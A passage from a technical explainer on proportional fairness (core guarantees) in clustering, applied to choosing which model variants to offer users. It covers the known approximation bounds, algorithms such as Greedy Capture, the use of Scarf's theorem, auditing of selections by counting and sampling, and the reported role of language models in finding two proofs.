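This is possible only if ρ is less than 2. For general distances, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the region fits in a ball of radius d(x, y)/(ρ − 1) around y, so the same calculation gives 1 + √2 again.

The factor of 2 in Euclidean spaces requires the condition on candidates, which Cookson and colleagues omit when they summarize the result. The instance that reaches 1 + √2 lies on a line, where distance is Euclidean, and its factor exceeds 2 because the provider can choose only from a fixed list. If every point on the line were a candidate, Greedy Capture would first open the midpoint between −1 and 0.414, at radius 0.707. No two users in that half could then both improve by a factor of more than 1.71.

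So a provider choosing among a dozen finished variants can't claim the factor of 2 just because it measures distance in a Euclidean embedding. It would also need to be able to build a variant for any point in that space. Even then, Micha and Shah show that the worst case remains 1 + √2 in two or more dimensions if distance is instead the sum or the maximum of the coordinate differences.

### Exact core selections on trees

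Micha and Shah also found that a core selection always exists when users are at the nodes of a tree, a network where exactly one path connects any two nodes, and distance is the number of steps between them. Every node must be a candidate, including those without users.

The method for trees, which is different from Greedy Capture, takes any node as the root, with the others below it, and works upward from the lowest nodes. Whenever a node has a quota of users at or below it, the method opens a variant there and removes that node and everything below it. If any users remain at the end, it also opens a variant at the root.

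The proof that no group can block uses each user's anchor, the nearest opened variant at or above them. A user has to pass through their anchor to reach any node that isn't below it, so only nodes below it can be an improvement. If two members of a coalition have different anchors, the new variant y must lie below both for both to gain, so one anchor is below the other. The member with the higher anchor then has to pass through the lower one, which is already open, to reach y, and so gains nothing.

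All members must therefore share one anchor. They must also be in the branch below the anchor that contains y, since otherwise their paths to y would pass through the anchor. But then that branch held a quota of users when the method reached it, so the method would have opened a variant there.

A line is an even simpler case. If variants can go anywhere on the line, placing one at every n/k-th user from left to right gives a core selection. In the running example, these are the fourth, eighth and twelfth users, so the selection is {20, 100, 104}.

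| Guarantee | Distance | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + √2)-core, by Greedy Capture | any | any list |
| 2-core, by Greedy Capture | Euclidean | every point of the space |
| core | steps in a tree | every node |
| core | along a line | every point |

### Where exact answers are hard to compute

Outside such special cases, a core selection can be hard to find even when one exists. Micha and Shah prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard for users and a finite list of candidates in the plane. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a core selection in every instance that has one.

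The proof turns a logical formula into a clustering instance with a quota of two. Each variable becomes a row of points that are both users and candidates, and the nearest neighbor of each point is the next one in the row. Two adjacent users can block unless one of their positions has a variant. The provider has only enough variants for half the points, so it must choose every other one, and the two ways of doing this stand for "true" and "false". Further points link the rows so that a core selection exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

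This result matters less to a provider that wants only a handful of variants, because in these instances k grows with the number of users. There are 20 ways to choose three variants from six, and about 2.1 million ways to choose five from fifty, so a computer can check them all.

### When a variant may go anywhere

Free placement improves the Euclidean guarantee but makes Greedy Capture harder to run, because the algorithm can't grow a ball around each of infinitely many points. To make its first choice, it has to find the smallest ball that contains a quota of users. Micha and Shah show that running the algorithm exactly is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can be large, but takes polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed. An approximate version runs in polynomial time in any number of dimensions and achieves a factor of 2 + ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

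A simpler approach is to consider only the users' own positions as candidates. Micha and Shah show that this at most doubles the factor. Suppose a group could improve by a factor of more than 2ρ by moving to some point y. Let i be the member nearest to y. For every other member j,

d(j, i) ≤ d(j, y) + d(y, i) ≤ 2 · d(j, y).

The group could therefore improve by more than ρ by moving to i's position, which was already a candidate.

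Micha and Shah conclude that running Greedy Capture on the users' positions gives a factor of 4 in Euclidean space. They get 4 by doubling their factor of 2, but their proof of that factor requires every point to be a candidate. Doubling the general bound instead gives 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that another algorithm, SEAR, considers only the users' positions and achieves a factor of 3 in polynomial time.

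Sampling also works with free placement, but the first bound on the sample size no longer applies because it depends on the number of candidates. Micha and Shah give a bound for Euclidean distance that depends instead on the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional embeddings need larger samples.

### Unused places and poor fits

Greedy Capture may return fewer than k variants. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, two users are at 0, one is at 1, and the provider may choose three variants. The algorithm opens variants at 0 and 1, which capture all three users, and leaves the third slot unused. This is harmless, since every user already has a perfect match.

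Greedy Capture can also leave users badly served unnecessarily. In the earlier case of five users at 100, five at 104 and two at 0, again with three places, variants 100 and 104 open immediately. The two users at 0 fall short of the quota of four, so they wait until the ball at 100 reaches them, at radius 100. The algorithm then stops, although the provider could use the third place for variant 0 and leave nobody with any loss. Chen and colleagues warn that, with two variants to choose and users split 40% and 60% between two separate clusters, Greedy Capture may similarly open variants only in the larger cluster.

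The provider can fill unused places with any candidates it likes. An extra variant never raises anyone's loss, so a group that couldn't improve by more than a factor of 1 + √2 before still can't. The provider could therefore add the variant that most reduces the total loss, or the one that most helps the worst-served user.

Greedy Capture can use all its places on poor choices, leaving none to fill. Suppose the scattered group in the running example has three users at 0 and one at 20, instead of two at each. The ball at 10 still reaches all four first, at radius 10, so Greedy Capture again returns {10, 100, 104}. The total loss is 40. Replacing variant 10 with variant 0 would halve the total, and the selection would still be in the core, because only the user at 20 would have any loss. That user's loss would double from 10 to 20, though. Greedy Capture picks variant 10 because it opens whichever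 ball fills first, without comparing total losses.

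## How close to the core a selection can always get

An existence bound describes the best selection available in the worst possible instance, whether or not there is a practical way to find that selection. Greedy Capture gives an upper bound of 1 + √2, about 2.414. One bad instance is enough to prove a lower bound, and the six-user table proves one of 2.

Chen and colleagues established both numbers in 2019, and nobody improved either for general distances until June 2026, when Cookson, Deltl and Oh raised the lower bound to 2.1508. In August they showed that the exact answer is 2 if every user's own position is among the candidates.

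### From one variant to many

Searching for bad instances is easiest with a single variant, but in that case only the Droop quota allows majority cycles. Cookson and colleagues therefore used copying to turn a lower bound for the Droop quota into one for the Hare quota.

Take an instance with n users in which every selection of k variants has a blocking coalition under the Droop quota. Let ℓ be the smallest number of users that meets this quota, so ℓ · (k + 1) is greater than n. Place ℓ copies of the instance so far apart that a variant in one copy is useless in the others, and let the provider choose n variants in total. The copies contain ℓ · n users, so the Hare quota is ℓ. Giving every copy k + 1 variants would take ℓ · (k + 1) variants, which is more than n. Some copy therefore gets at most k variants, and at least ℓ users in it can block, which is enough to meet the Hare quota.

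With three users and one variant, ℓ is 2. The argument then produces two copies with six users and three variants in total, which is the table from Chen and colleagues. The other direction is immediate because any group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota. The best factor that holds for all instances is therefore the same under both quotas. Kellerhals and Peters had noticed that the known bounds coincided and suggested starting with the case of one variant.

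### Majority cycles

The arrows that Cookson and colleagues draw between candidates also work for the α-core, if each arrow means that a strict majority would each cut their distance by more than a factor of α. If the α-core is empty, there must again be a cycle, which leads to a short proof that α = 1 + √2 is enough to guarantee a nonempty α-core when choosing one variant.

Let x, y and z be consecutive candidates on the cycle. Any two strict majorities share at least one user. So there is a user i who gains by moving to x and gains again by moving from x to y. Likewise, there is a user j who gains by moving from x to y and again from y to z. Then

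α · d(j, y) < d(j, x) ≤ d(j, y) + d(i, y) + d(i, x) < d(j, y) + (1/α + 1) · d(i, x).

The first step holds because j gains by a factor of more than α. The second is the triangle inequality, and the third holds because i gains by more than α too. Rearranging gives

d(j, y) < (α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) · d(i, x).

The same inequality holds at every step of the cycle, and the last step leads back to user i and candidate x. If the multiplier were 1 or less, d(i, x) would be smaller than itself. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if α² − 2α − 1 is negative, which means α is less than 1 + √2.

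The argument bounds each step separately by its worst case, but the distances in a real instance have to satisfy all the triangle inequalities together. In a cycle of three, for example, the candidate after y is also the one before x. Cookson and colleagues use this extra link to lower the limit to 2, which the three-user table attains.

### The computer search for worse instances

To find out how bad longer cycles can be, Cookson and colleagues first narrowed down the instances they had to examine. They showed that every candidate outside the shortest cycle can be discarded. They also showed that m candidates never require more than m distinct user positions, provided that the number of users can differ from one position to another.

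They then wrote a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which users belong to which majority, and the remaining variables are the distances and the share of users at each position. For a given α, the program either finds an instance with a cycle or establishes that there is none. Repeating this for different values of α locates the threshold. The authors later proved the thresholds by hand:

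| Number of candidates | Smallest factor that is always attainable (one variant, Droop quota) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0775 |
| 6 | 2.1019 |

Adding a fourth candidate does not change the worst case, which is still a cycle of three, because a cycle through all four has a factor of at most 1.8393. The worst instances for five and six candidates each need only nine users, and every majority in them has exactly five members.

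These thresholds can help a provider pick one default variant from a short list. With six candidates, there is always at least one under which no strict majority can gain by more than a factor of 2.1019. The provider can find one by checking all six.

The program became too slow beyond six candidates, so Cookson and colleagues decided by hand which users belonged to which majority and had the computer find only the distances. This approach gave the bound of 2.1508, using 37 candidates and 37 user positions.

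The resulting population is very unlike a typical one. One position holds 47.7% of the users and another holds 33.7%. The larger group is in the majority at roughly every other step of the cycle and the smaller group is in it at the steps between, with many tiny groups supplying the rest of each majority. The smallest majority has 50.0001% of the users. The instance shows that no factor below 2.1508 can be guaranteed in every case, but it gives no reason to expect a gap that large among real users.

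The instance's relevance to a provider offering only a few variants also depends on the quota. The instance has a million users when each is listed individually, so under the Hare quota the copying argument needs 500,001 copies and a million variants to produce a bad instance. Under the Droop quota, two copies are enough for a provider that offers three variants, because one copy gets at most one of the three and a majority of that copy's users is more than a quarter of all users. The nine-user instance with six candidates needs far fewer copies under the Hare quota. Five copies give an instance with 45 users and nine variants in which no selection achieves a factor below 2.1019.

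### One variant that can go anywhere

Researchers in computational geometry had been studying almost the same problem under another name. In spatial models of voting, voters and policies are points, and each voter prefers the nearer policy. Aronov, de Berg and colleagues (2020), in *On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games*, introduced the β-plurality point, a relaxed version of a Condorcet winner. A point p is a β-plurality point, for some β of at most 1, if for every other point q at least half of the voters satisfy

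β · d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q).

If at least half of the users satisfy this, no strict majority can cut its members' distances by more than a factor of 1/β. Kellerhals and Peters used this to show that p is a β-plurality point exactly when offering p alone is in the α-core under the Droop quota, with α = 1/β. In the usual β-plurality problem, the chosen point can be anywhere in the space, including at any user's position.

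Filtser and Filtser (2020) proved in *Plurality in Spatial Voting Games with Constant β* that 1 + √2 is always attainable in this setting as well, and that 2 is sometimes the best possible. Their bad instance can be drawn on a clock face, with three users at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Distance is the number of hours along the rim, and the single variant can go anywhere on the rim. If the provider puts it at 1 o'clock, the users at 4 and 8 have losses of 3 and 5. Moving it to 5:30 would halve those losses to 1.5 and 2.5. Wherever the provider puts the variant, some other position would halve the losses of two of the three users.

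The same happens on any network that contains a loop, as long as variants can lie anywhere along its edges. On a tree, which has no loops, an exact Condorcet winner always exists.

Cookson and colleagues adapted the clock to the case in which the candidates are exactly the users' positions. They put 30% of the users at each of the three main positions and spread the remaining 10% evenly around the rim. Any two main groups still form a majority, and with enough positions the factor comes arbitrarily close to 2. Chen and colleagues had earlier given an instance for this case with a factor of only 1.5.

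The factor is much smaller with straight-line distance in the plane. Aronov and colleagues proved that it is exactly 2/√3, or about 1.155, for one variant. The worst case is three users at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides have length 1 and the variant is in the center, each user is about 0.577 away from it. Moving the variant to the midpoint of a side would put two of them 0.5 away.

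### Why a factor of 2 is enough when users' positions are candidates

In August 2026, Cookson and colleagues proved that if every user's position is a candidate, there is always a selection in the 2-core under the Droop quota. The selected variants can all be at users' positions, even if coalitions may demand candidates elsewhere. The clock example shows that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered in general. When only one variant is selected, the theorem also settles the β-plurality problem for general distances, with β = 1/2.

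The proof starts with an exact core solution to an easier problem in which variants can be selected fractionally. A fractional selection spreads a total mass of at most 1 over the candidates. An ordinary selection of k variants corresponds to putting a mass of 1/k on each. A coalition may use mass up to its share of the population, so a third of the users can use up to 1/3.

Let δ be the smallest share of the population that meets the Droop quota. User i's fractional loss, R(i), is the radius of the smallest ball around i that contains at least δ mass from the selection. If the whole selection has mass less than δ, R(i) is a fixed number larger than any distance. A fractional selection is in the fractional core if no coalition, using only its own mass, could give every member a smaller radius.

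On the clock, two of the three users make a majority, so δ is 2/3. A fractional selection with a mass of 1/3 at each of 2, 6 and 10 o'clock is in the fractional core. Every user is 2 hours from two of these points, so every radius is 2. For two users to both get smaller radii, they would have to place their entire 2/3 less than 2 hours from both of them, which is impossible because they are 4 hours apart. All three users together would need a separate 2/3 that close to each of them, or 2 in total, and they have only 1.

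Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem guarantees that such a selection exists in every instance. It concerns cooperative games in which each coalition has a set of outcomes it can obtain by itself and members cannot pay one another. Such a game has a nonempty core if it is balanced. Suppose every player divides one unit of time among several coalitions, and all members of a coalition give it the same amount of time. The game is balanced if, for every such division, any levels of satisfaction that all these coalitions could secure for their own members can also be achieved for everyone at once. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) gives a recent derivation of the theorem.

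Fractional selections form a balanced game because masses can be averaged. If each coalition has a plan for its own mass, the plans can be combined by weighting each one by the fraction of time its members spend in that coalition. For any user, the weights of the plans that involve them add up to 1. Each user's share of the population is therefore counted exactly once, so the total mass is at most 1. If each plan involving user i places at least δ mass within some radius of i, the combined plan does too.

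On the clock, each user can split their time equally between two pairs. The pair at 12 and 4 would put its 2/3 at 2 o'clock, the pair at 4 and 8 at 6 o'clock, and the pair at 8 and 12 at 10 o'clock. Halving these plans and adding them gives 1/3 at each point, which is the selection above.

The last step turns the fractional selection into k actual variants:

1. Draw a ball of radius R(i) around every user i.
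2. Go through the users from the smallest radius to the largest.
3. Open a variant at a user's position if no candidate in that user's ball is also in the ball of a user already chosen.

At most k variants open. The chosen users' balls share no candidates, and each contains a mass of at least δ, which is more than 1/(k + 1). The total mass is at most 1, so there are fewer than k + 1 balls.

Nobody's loss exceeds 2 · R(i). If user i was passed over, some candidate c is in both i's ball and the ball of a chosen user j with an equal or smaller radius. Therefore

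d(i, j) ≤ d(i, c) + d(c, j) ≤ R(i) + R(j) ≤ 2 · R(i).

Suppose a coalition that meets the quota could cut every member's distance by more than a factor of 2 by moving to some candidate y. Then, for every member i, d(i, y) would be less than half of i's loss, and so less than R(i). But the coalition has at least δ to allocate, and putting it on y would give every member a smaller radius. This contradicts the choice of a fractional selection in the core.

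On the clock, all three radii are equal, so the rounding can start with the user at 12. That user's ball runs from 10 to 2 and touches the other two users' balls, so the rounding opens no other variant. The users at 4 and 8 each have a loss of 4 and could cut it to 2 by moving to 6 o'clock. The 2-core allows this improvement, which is by a factor of exactly 2.

The proof uses the condition on candidates only when it opens variants at users' positions. With a fixed list, one could instead open a candidate somewhere in the chosen user's ball. This would add a third part, of length at most R(j), to the route from i and raise the factor to 3, which is worse than Greedy Capture's.

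### How a language model found the proof

ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the theorem's proof and all the supporting lemmas. Cookson and colleagues first gave it the full problem, which it failed to solve even after many rounds of thinking. They then asked it about β-plurality, the case of one variant. It found a simple proof that works by solving a linear program and rounding the optimal solution to a single point.

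The authors then gave the model the general problem again, with this proof in the prompt. They suggested a similar strategy of finding an object resembling an exact core and rounding it to a selection in the 2-core. This time the model used Scarf's theorem to find the fractional selection. The authors checked the proof and rewrote it heavily for clarity, but kept its central arguments.

### The known bounds

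| Where variants can go | Number of variants and quota | Some instance needs at least | Always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| any fixed list, any distance | any number, either quota | 2.1508 | 2.414 |
| a list that includes every user's position, any distance | any number, either quota | 2 | 2 |
| every point of a Euclidean space with two or more dimensions | any number, either quota | 1.155 | 2 |
| every point of the Euclidean plane | one, Droop | 1.155 | 1.155 |
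| every point of three-dimensional Euclidean space | one, Droop | 1.155 | 1.732 |
| every point of a Euclidean space with four or more dimensions | one, Droop | 1.155 | 1.795 |
| every node of a tree | any number, Hare | 1 | 1 |

Cookson and colleagues consider the gap for fixed lists, between 2.1508 and 2.414, the largest open theoretical problem about the core in clustering. The Euclidean bounds for one variant come from Aronov and colleagues and from Filtser and Filtser. Kellerhals and Peters found no way to extend these methods to several variants, because the proofs construct only one point.

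### Finished variants and made-to-measure ones

A provider choosing from a fixed list of a dozen finished models is guaranteed a selection with a factor of at most 2.414, and no method could guarantee a factor below 2.1508 for every possible list and population. If the provider could instead train a variant to any user's taste, a selection with a factor of 2 would always exist. It would consist of k variants, each made for one actual user, and everyone else would use the nearest.

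The theorem requires a candidate at distance zero from each user, one that fits that user perfectly, and being able to train new variants does not guarantee this. In the setting of Kim and colleagues, where every weighting of a few rewards has its own best policy, the condition holds for users whose wishes match some weighting, but not for a user who cares about something that none of the rewards measure. Personas come closer to meeting the condition when users want only a certain tone, since the provider can write a system prompt for any tone a user describes.

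Suppose the provider can offer a candidate within a distance ε of any user. Opening the nearest candidate to each chosen user, instead of one at the user's exact position, adds at most ε to anyone's loss. So for every group that meets the quota and every candidate y, some member i has a loss of at most 2 · d(i, y) + ε. If ε is large, the provider is better off relying on the bound for fixed lists.

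### Knowing that a selection exists without finding it

Greedy Capture is fast, but the factor of 2 comes without a fast algorithm. Rounding a fractional selection takes polynomial time, but finding that selection may not. Cookson and colleagues note that finding the point guaranteed by Scarf's theorem is PPAD-complete in general. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them. This hardness result applies to balanced games in general, so the games that arise from clustering might be easier.

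When k is small, a provider can again check every selection instead, and by the theorem it needs to try only sets of users' positions. With 200 distinct positions and three variants, there are about 1.3 million sets, which is manageable. With five variants there are about 2.5 billion, and the provider must check each one against every candidate. For larger problems where variants can go anywhere, SEAR is still a fast alternative, with a factor of 3.

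### Exact core selections from yes-or-no answers

An approximation factor is needed because distances rank the variants so finely. A provider could instead ask each user only which variants are acceptable. If the provider offers one variant, the candidate that most users accept is then always in the core, because a majority that accepted only a rival would give the rival more support. If the provider offers several and each user needs only one acceptable variant, a selection in the core also always exists. The provider can find one by selecting any candidate that a quota of unserved users accept, setting those users aside and repeating.

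The problem is much harder if users benefit from every acceptable variant on offer and a group the size of r quotas can demand r variants together. Whether the core could be empty in this case had been a central open question in voting theory. In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved that the core is never empty and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a core selection. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the authors.

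Their proof gives each user a budget of 1 to spend on acceptable variants in the selection. The payments must meet three conditions:

- Each user keeps a reserve at least as large as their largest single payment.
- No chosen variant receives more than one quota in payments.
- The users who accept any given unchosen variant hold less than one quota in reserve between them.

Such payments rule out a blocking coalition. Suppose a coalition proposes a set of variants that gives every member more acceptable ones than before. Let each member repeat their old payments for the previously chosen variants in the set and pay their whole reserve for each acceptable new one. For every variant a member loses, they pay at least as much for a new one, and they pay their reserve for at least one further new variant. Each member therefore pays at least 1 in total. But each old variant in the set receives at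 most a quota and each new one receives less, so the coalition has too few members to be entitled to that many variants.

Becker and colleagues show that some selection always has suitable payments, and they find such a selection by repeatedly swapping single candidates. This result doesn't change the clustering bounds, because yes-or-no answers don't record how much better one acceptable variant is than another. For example, if every user in the three-user cycle accepted all three variants, any one variant would be in the core, even though two of the users could halve their distances by switching to another.

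## What proportionality costs in average fit, and how violations are checked

In the running example, moving from the selection with the best average fit to the core raises the total loss from 16 to 40 and the k-means objective from 32 to 400. In other instances, the increase can be arbitrarily large. Chen and colleagues show this with six users and three variants, in an instance much like Jung and colleagues' example with two outliers. Two users are at position a, two at b, one at c and one at d, and these four positions are the candidates. The distance between a and b is 1, and every other distance is a large number D.

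As in that example, a core selection has to include the positions of both pairs, a and b. Whichever of the users at c and d misses out then has a loss of D. The classical objectives favor giving c and d a variant each and letting the other four users share:

| Objective | {a, c, d} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2 | D² |
| k-median | 2 | D |
| k-center | 1 | D |

If D is 1,000, the core selection has 500 times the total loss. Relaxing the core to the α-core doesn't help, however large α is, because the two users at b can cut their loss from 1 to 0. Conversely, any selection within a fixed factor of the best value on one of the three objectives must include c and d once D is large enough, so it leaves out a or b and is outside every α-core.

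### Why a better algorithm would not help

The table compares the selections themselves, so the loss in average fit comes from requiring proportionality and not from the method used to find a selection. With six users and three variants, each user has a claim to half a variant. The two users at a can pool their halves to claim one, and so can the two at b. The users at c and d also have two halves between them, but no single variant suits both.

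Micha and Shah illustrate the same conflict with the city of 10,000 people and its ten suburbs. A method such as k-means would put one of the eleven parks in the city and one in each suburb, while under equal entitlement the suburbs share one park. Sharing that park may save city residents a few minutes' walk, but 900 people have to travel to another suburb.

The loss in average fit can grow this large because the core doesn't account for the absolute size of a gain. The users at b gain 1 each, and the user who loses a variant loses D. The factor α doesn't capture this difference, since it only compares each user's new distance with that user's old one. If a provider ignored any gain of 1 or less, {a, c, d} would be acceptable. But the provider would have to judge which distances people notice and compare distances between users, which the core doesn't require.

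### Finding the cheapest selection that is nearly fair

Even when the entitlement permits a selection with low total loss, Greedy Capture may miss it, because it doesn't take total loss into account. With a short list of candidates, the provider can try every selection, discard those outside the α-core for its chosen α, and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Repeating this for several values of α shows how much each degree of fairness adds to the total loss. If the candidates at 100 and 104 in the running example were at 99.5 and 104.5 instead, the lowest total loss in the 4-core would be 16, and the lowest for any smaller α would be 44.

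For longer lists, Chen and colleagues minimize the k-median objective by linear programming, with approximate proportionality as a constraint. The program may open a fraction of a variant and divide a user among several variants. Let o(c) be the fraction of candidate c that it opens, and s(i, c) the fraction of user i that it assigns to c. Let q(c) be the distance from c to its n/k-th nearest user, which is the radius at which a ball around c first holds a quota. The program minimizes the sum of d(i, c) · s(i, c) over all users and candidates, under these constraints:

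- For each user i, the fractions s(i, c) add up to 1.
- No s(i, c) exceeds o(c), so users go only to variants that are open to that extent.
- The fractions o(c) add up to at most k.
- For each candidate c, the fractions opened within a distance of γ · q(c) from c add up to at least 1.
- All fractions lie between 0 and 1.

Without the fourth constraint, this is the standard linear program for k-median. The fourth puts a whole variant's worth of openings near every candidate that a quota of users might demand. It stands in for proportionality because of a short argument with the triangle inequality. Suppose every candidate c has a chosen variant within γ · q(c), and a group that meets the quota wants to move to c. Its farthest member i is at least q(c) away from c, so

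loss(i, X) ≤ d(i, c) + γ · q(c) ≤ (1 + γ) · d(i, c).

So the selection is in the (1 + γ)-core. Conversely, if a selection is in the ρ-core, the n/k users nearest to c can't all gain by more than a factor of ρ, so at least one of them has a chosen variant within ρ times their own distance to c. That variant is at most (1 + ρ) · q(c) from c. Setting γ = 1 + ρ therefore keeps every ρ-core selection available to the program.

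The remaining step turns fractional openings into whole variants. Chen and colleagues adapt an existing rounding method, which assumes that every user's position is a candidate. It merges nearby users into a smaller set of locations and moves the fractional openings there, so that each location that still has an opening is either half open or fully open. Any candidate c then has either one fully open location or two half-open ones within 9γ · q(c). The method opens every fully open location, and for each half-open one it opens either that location or the nearest other one. Two half-open locations within 9γ · q(c) of c are at most 18γ · q(c) apart, so some variant opens within 27γ · q(c) of c.

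If some ρ-core selection has a total loss of L, the result has a total loss of at most 8L and is in the (27(1 + ρ) + 1)-core. If that selection is in the exact core (ρ = 1), the result is in the 55-core. When the candidates are exactly the users' positions, the 27 in the formula drops to 13, so the result for ρ = 1 is in the 27-core. These core guarantees are weak compared with Greedy Capture's 2.414, but Greedy Capture has no bound on the total loss.

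Later research on individual fairness achieved better constants for a constraint of the same form, with a radius around each user instead of each candidate. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) lists the results for k-median. An early algorithm could increase the radii by a factor of 7 and the k-median cost by a factor of 84. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (Vakilian and Yalçıner, 2021) reduced these factors to 3 and about 7.08. Kellerhals and Peters's conversion implies that a selection with a radius factor of 3 is in the 4-core if the candidates are exactly the users' positions, and in the 6-core if the candidates include those positions and others. However, the cost factor is relative to the lowest-cost selection that puts a variant within every user's own neighborhood radius, and there may be no such selection.

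Dabas and colleagues study a provider that pays a fee for each variant instead of having a fixed k. Their algorithm increases the radii by a factor of at most 3 and the cost, including fees, by a factor of at most 1.725. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a stretch below 3 with a constant cost factor. On real data, the cost averaged only 1.8% above the linear program's lower bound, and more than 99.8% of users had a variant within their original radius. In *Better Algorithms for Individually Fair k-Clustering* (2021), rounded selections for samples of 1,000 bank and census records also cost almost the same as the linear program's solution. A provider should therefore measure the fairness and cost of its own selection instead of assuming the worst case.

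### Checking a selection by counting

An audit can check for violations by counting, for each unchosen candidate, the users who would cut their distance by more than a factor of α if they switched to it. If the count reaches the quota, those users are a blocking coalition. Otherwise, no coalition can block with that candidate, because it could include only the users counted, and there are too few of them. The audit therefore doesn't have to examine each of the enormous number of groups that meet the quota.

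With a quota of four and α = 1, the audit of two selections in the running example looks like this:

| Selection | Unchosen candidate | Users who would gain | Blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 20, 102} | 10 | none | no |
| {0, 20, 102} | 100 | the four at 100 | yes |
| {0, 20, 102} | 104 | the four at 104 | yes |
| {10, 100, 104} | 0 | the two at 0 | no |
| {10, 100, 104} | 20 | the two at 20 | no |
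| {10, 100, 104} | 102 | none | no |

The audit also identifies who is complaining and which variant they want, so the provider knows what to change.

The smallest α for which a selection passes is calculated from the ratio of each user's loss to their distance from an unchosen candidate. With a quota of four, the fourth-largest ratio is the factor by which a coalition could improve with that candidate. The largest such value over all candidates is the selection's violation factor, and a value of 1 or less means the selection is in the core. For {0, 20, 102} and candidate 100, the four largest ratios are all 2/0, so the factor is infinite. For {10, 100, 104} and candidate 0, two users have a ratio of 10/0 and the next two have 10/20, so the fourth-largest ratio is 0.5. No other candidate gives a higher one.

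The whole calculation takes about (k + m) · n steps for m candidates. If the factor is above 2.414, the provider could certainly do better, for example by running Greedy Capture. A factor of 1.5 is harder to judge, since in some instances no selection achieves a factor as low as 2.15. Comparing it with the factors of other selections from the same list would show whether the provider could improve on it.

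The shortcut works because a user's gain from a variant doesn't depend on who else uses it. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) studies groups without a center, where a member's gain does depend on the other members. It leaves open whether any fast audit can estimate the true violation to within a constant factor.

### Auditing with a sample of users

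A provider with millions of users can audit a random sample. Measuring a group's share of the population to within ε/k requires a sample size that grows with k²/ε². Chen and colleagues also want the result to hold for every possible selection at once, so that the provider can use one sample both to choose a selection and to check it. The number of selections grows roughly like mᵏ, and its logarithm contributes another factor of k, which gives the k³/ε² in the bound for running Greedy Capture on a sample.

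The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, which also gives sample sizes that include the constant and the logarithmic factor. For five variants chosen from fifty candidates, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, a sample of about 27,700 users is enough to cover all selections at a given α. If the provider fixes its selection before drawing the sample, about 9,500 are enough, because only the fifty candidates need checking.

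As with Greedy Capture, sampling limits the guarantee to groups that exceed the quota by a fraction ε. With five variants and ε = 0.1, the audit could miss a coalition with between 20% and 22% of users. The provider can close this gap by lowering the quota to 18% of the sample, but it will then sometimes act on complaints from groups that are slightly too small.

These figures assume a uniform random sample. People who volunteer feedback may want different things from those who don't, and a larger sample of volunteers would not correct for that.

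If variants can go anywhere in a t-dimensional Euclidean space, Micha and Shah's bound on the sample size is about k² · (t · k · ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε² users, up to a constant, where δ is the allowed probability of error. For five variants and ε = 0.1 in a 1,000-dimensional embedding, that is roughly 20 million users. Fewer may be enough, but a provider that wants a guarantee from a modest sample should first choose a finite list of candidates.

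### The price on real data

Researchers have measured the trade-off between proportionality and average fit on standard datasets describing flowers, patients, census respondents and network connections, not on users of AI models. Distance in these experiments is the straight-line distance between recorded attributes, so it doesn't measure anyone's dissatisfaction. The experiments show how often the two goals conflict in data that wasn't designed to make them conflict.

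Chen and colleagues compared k-means++, a standard method for minimizing the k-means cost, with Greedy Capture and a local search they call Local Capture. Local Capture starts from a random selection and audits it for a target factor ρ. Whenever an unchosen candidate attracts a quota of users who would gain by more than ρ, the search swaps it in for the chosen variant with the fewest users. If the swaps come to an end, the selection is in the ρ-core, but they may go on forever. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest ρ at which the search stopped within a few rounds. They ran the comparison for a range of k:

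| Data | Violation factor | k-means cost |
|---|---|---|
| Iris: 150 flowers of three species | exactly proportional for both k-means++ and Local Capture | comparable |
| Diabetes: 768 patients | below 1.01 for Local Capture; k-means++ not always proportional | different, but generally of the same order of magnitude |
| KDD: 100,000 network connections | three to four orders of magnitude higher for k-means++ | three to four orders of magnitude higher for Local Capture |

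Greedy Capture did about as well as Local Capture on KDD, where the researchers computed the violation factors on 5,000 sampled connections with 400 candidates. On Iris and Diabetes, it had a worse violation factor than k-means++, so an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the fairest choice on easy data.

Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers cause the conflict in KDD. Three of its 23 classes, normal traffic and two kinds of attack, make up 98.3% of the data. The other twenty classes together fall far below the 10% quota for ten variants, so proportionality doesn't guarantee them a variant, but placing variants near any that lie far away can greatly lower the k-means objective.

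Later experiments found that proportionality worsened average fit by less, but they defined loss differently. Caragiannis and colleagues measured a user's loss by the average or maximum distance to the other members of the same cluster. They used the Iris data and 100-row samples from the Diabetes data and a census. Their version of Greedy Capture was considerably fairer than k-means++ and k-medoids, a method that minimizes the sum of distances to the centers. On each of three standard clustering objectives, where lower is better, its value was less than twice theirs.

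Cookson and colleagues, in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, combined the distance to the center with the distance to the farthest member of the cluster. They tested 5 to 25 clusters, again with samples of 100 from the two larger datasets. Their two algorithms came close to the exact core with slightly worse average fit. When the distance to the center had most of the weight, which is closest to choosing model variants, k-means++ was highly unfair but k-medoids was almost as fair as their algorithms. This fits the example with 49 users at each of 100 and 104, where k-means made all 98 share a variant and k-median did not, because k-means squares the losses and so gives distant users more influence. A provider that wants a low average loss could therefore start with k-median and audit the result.

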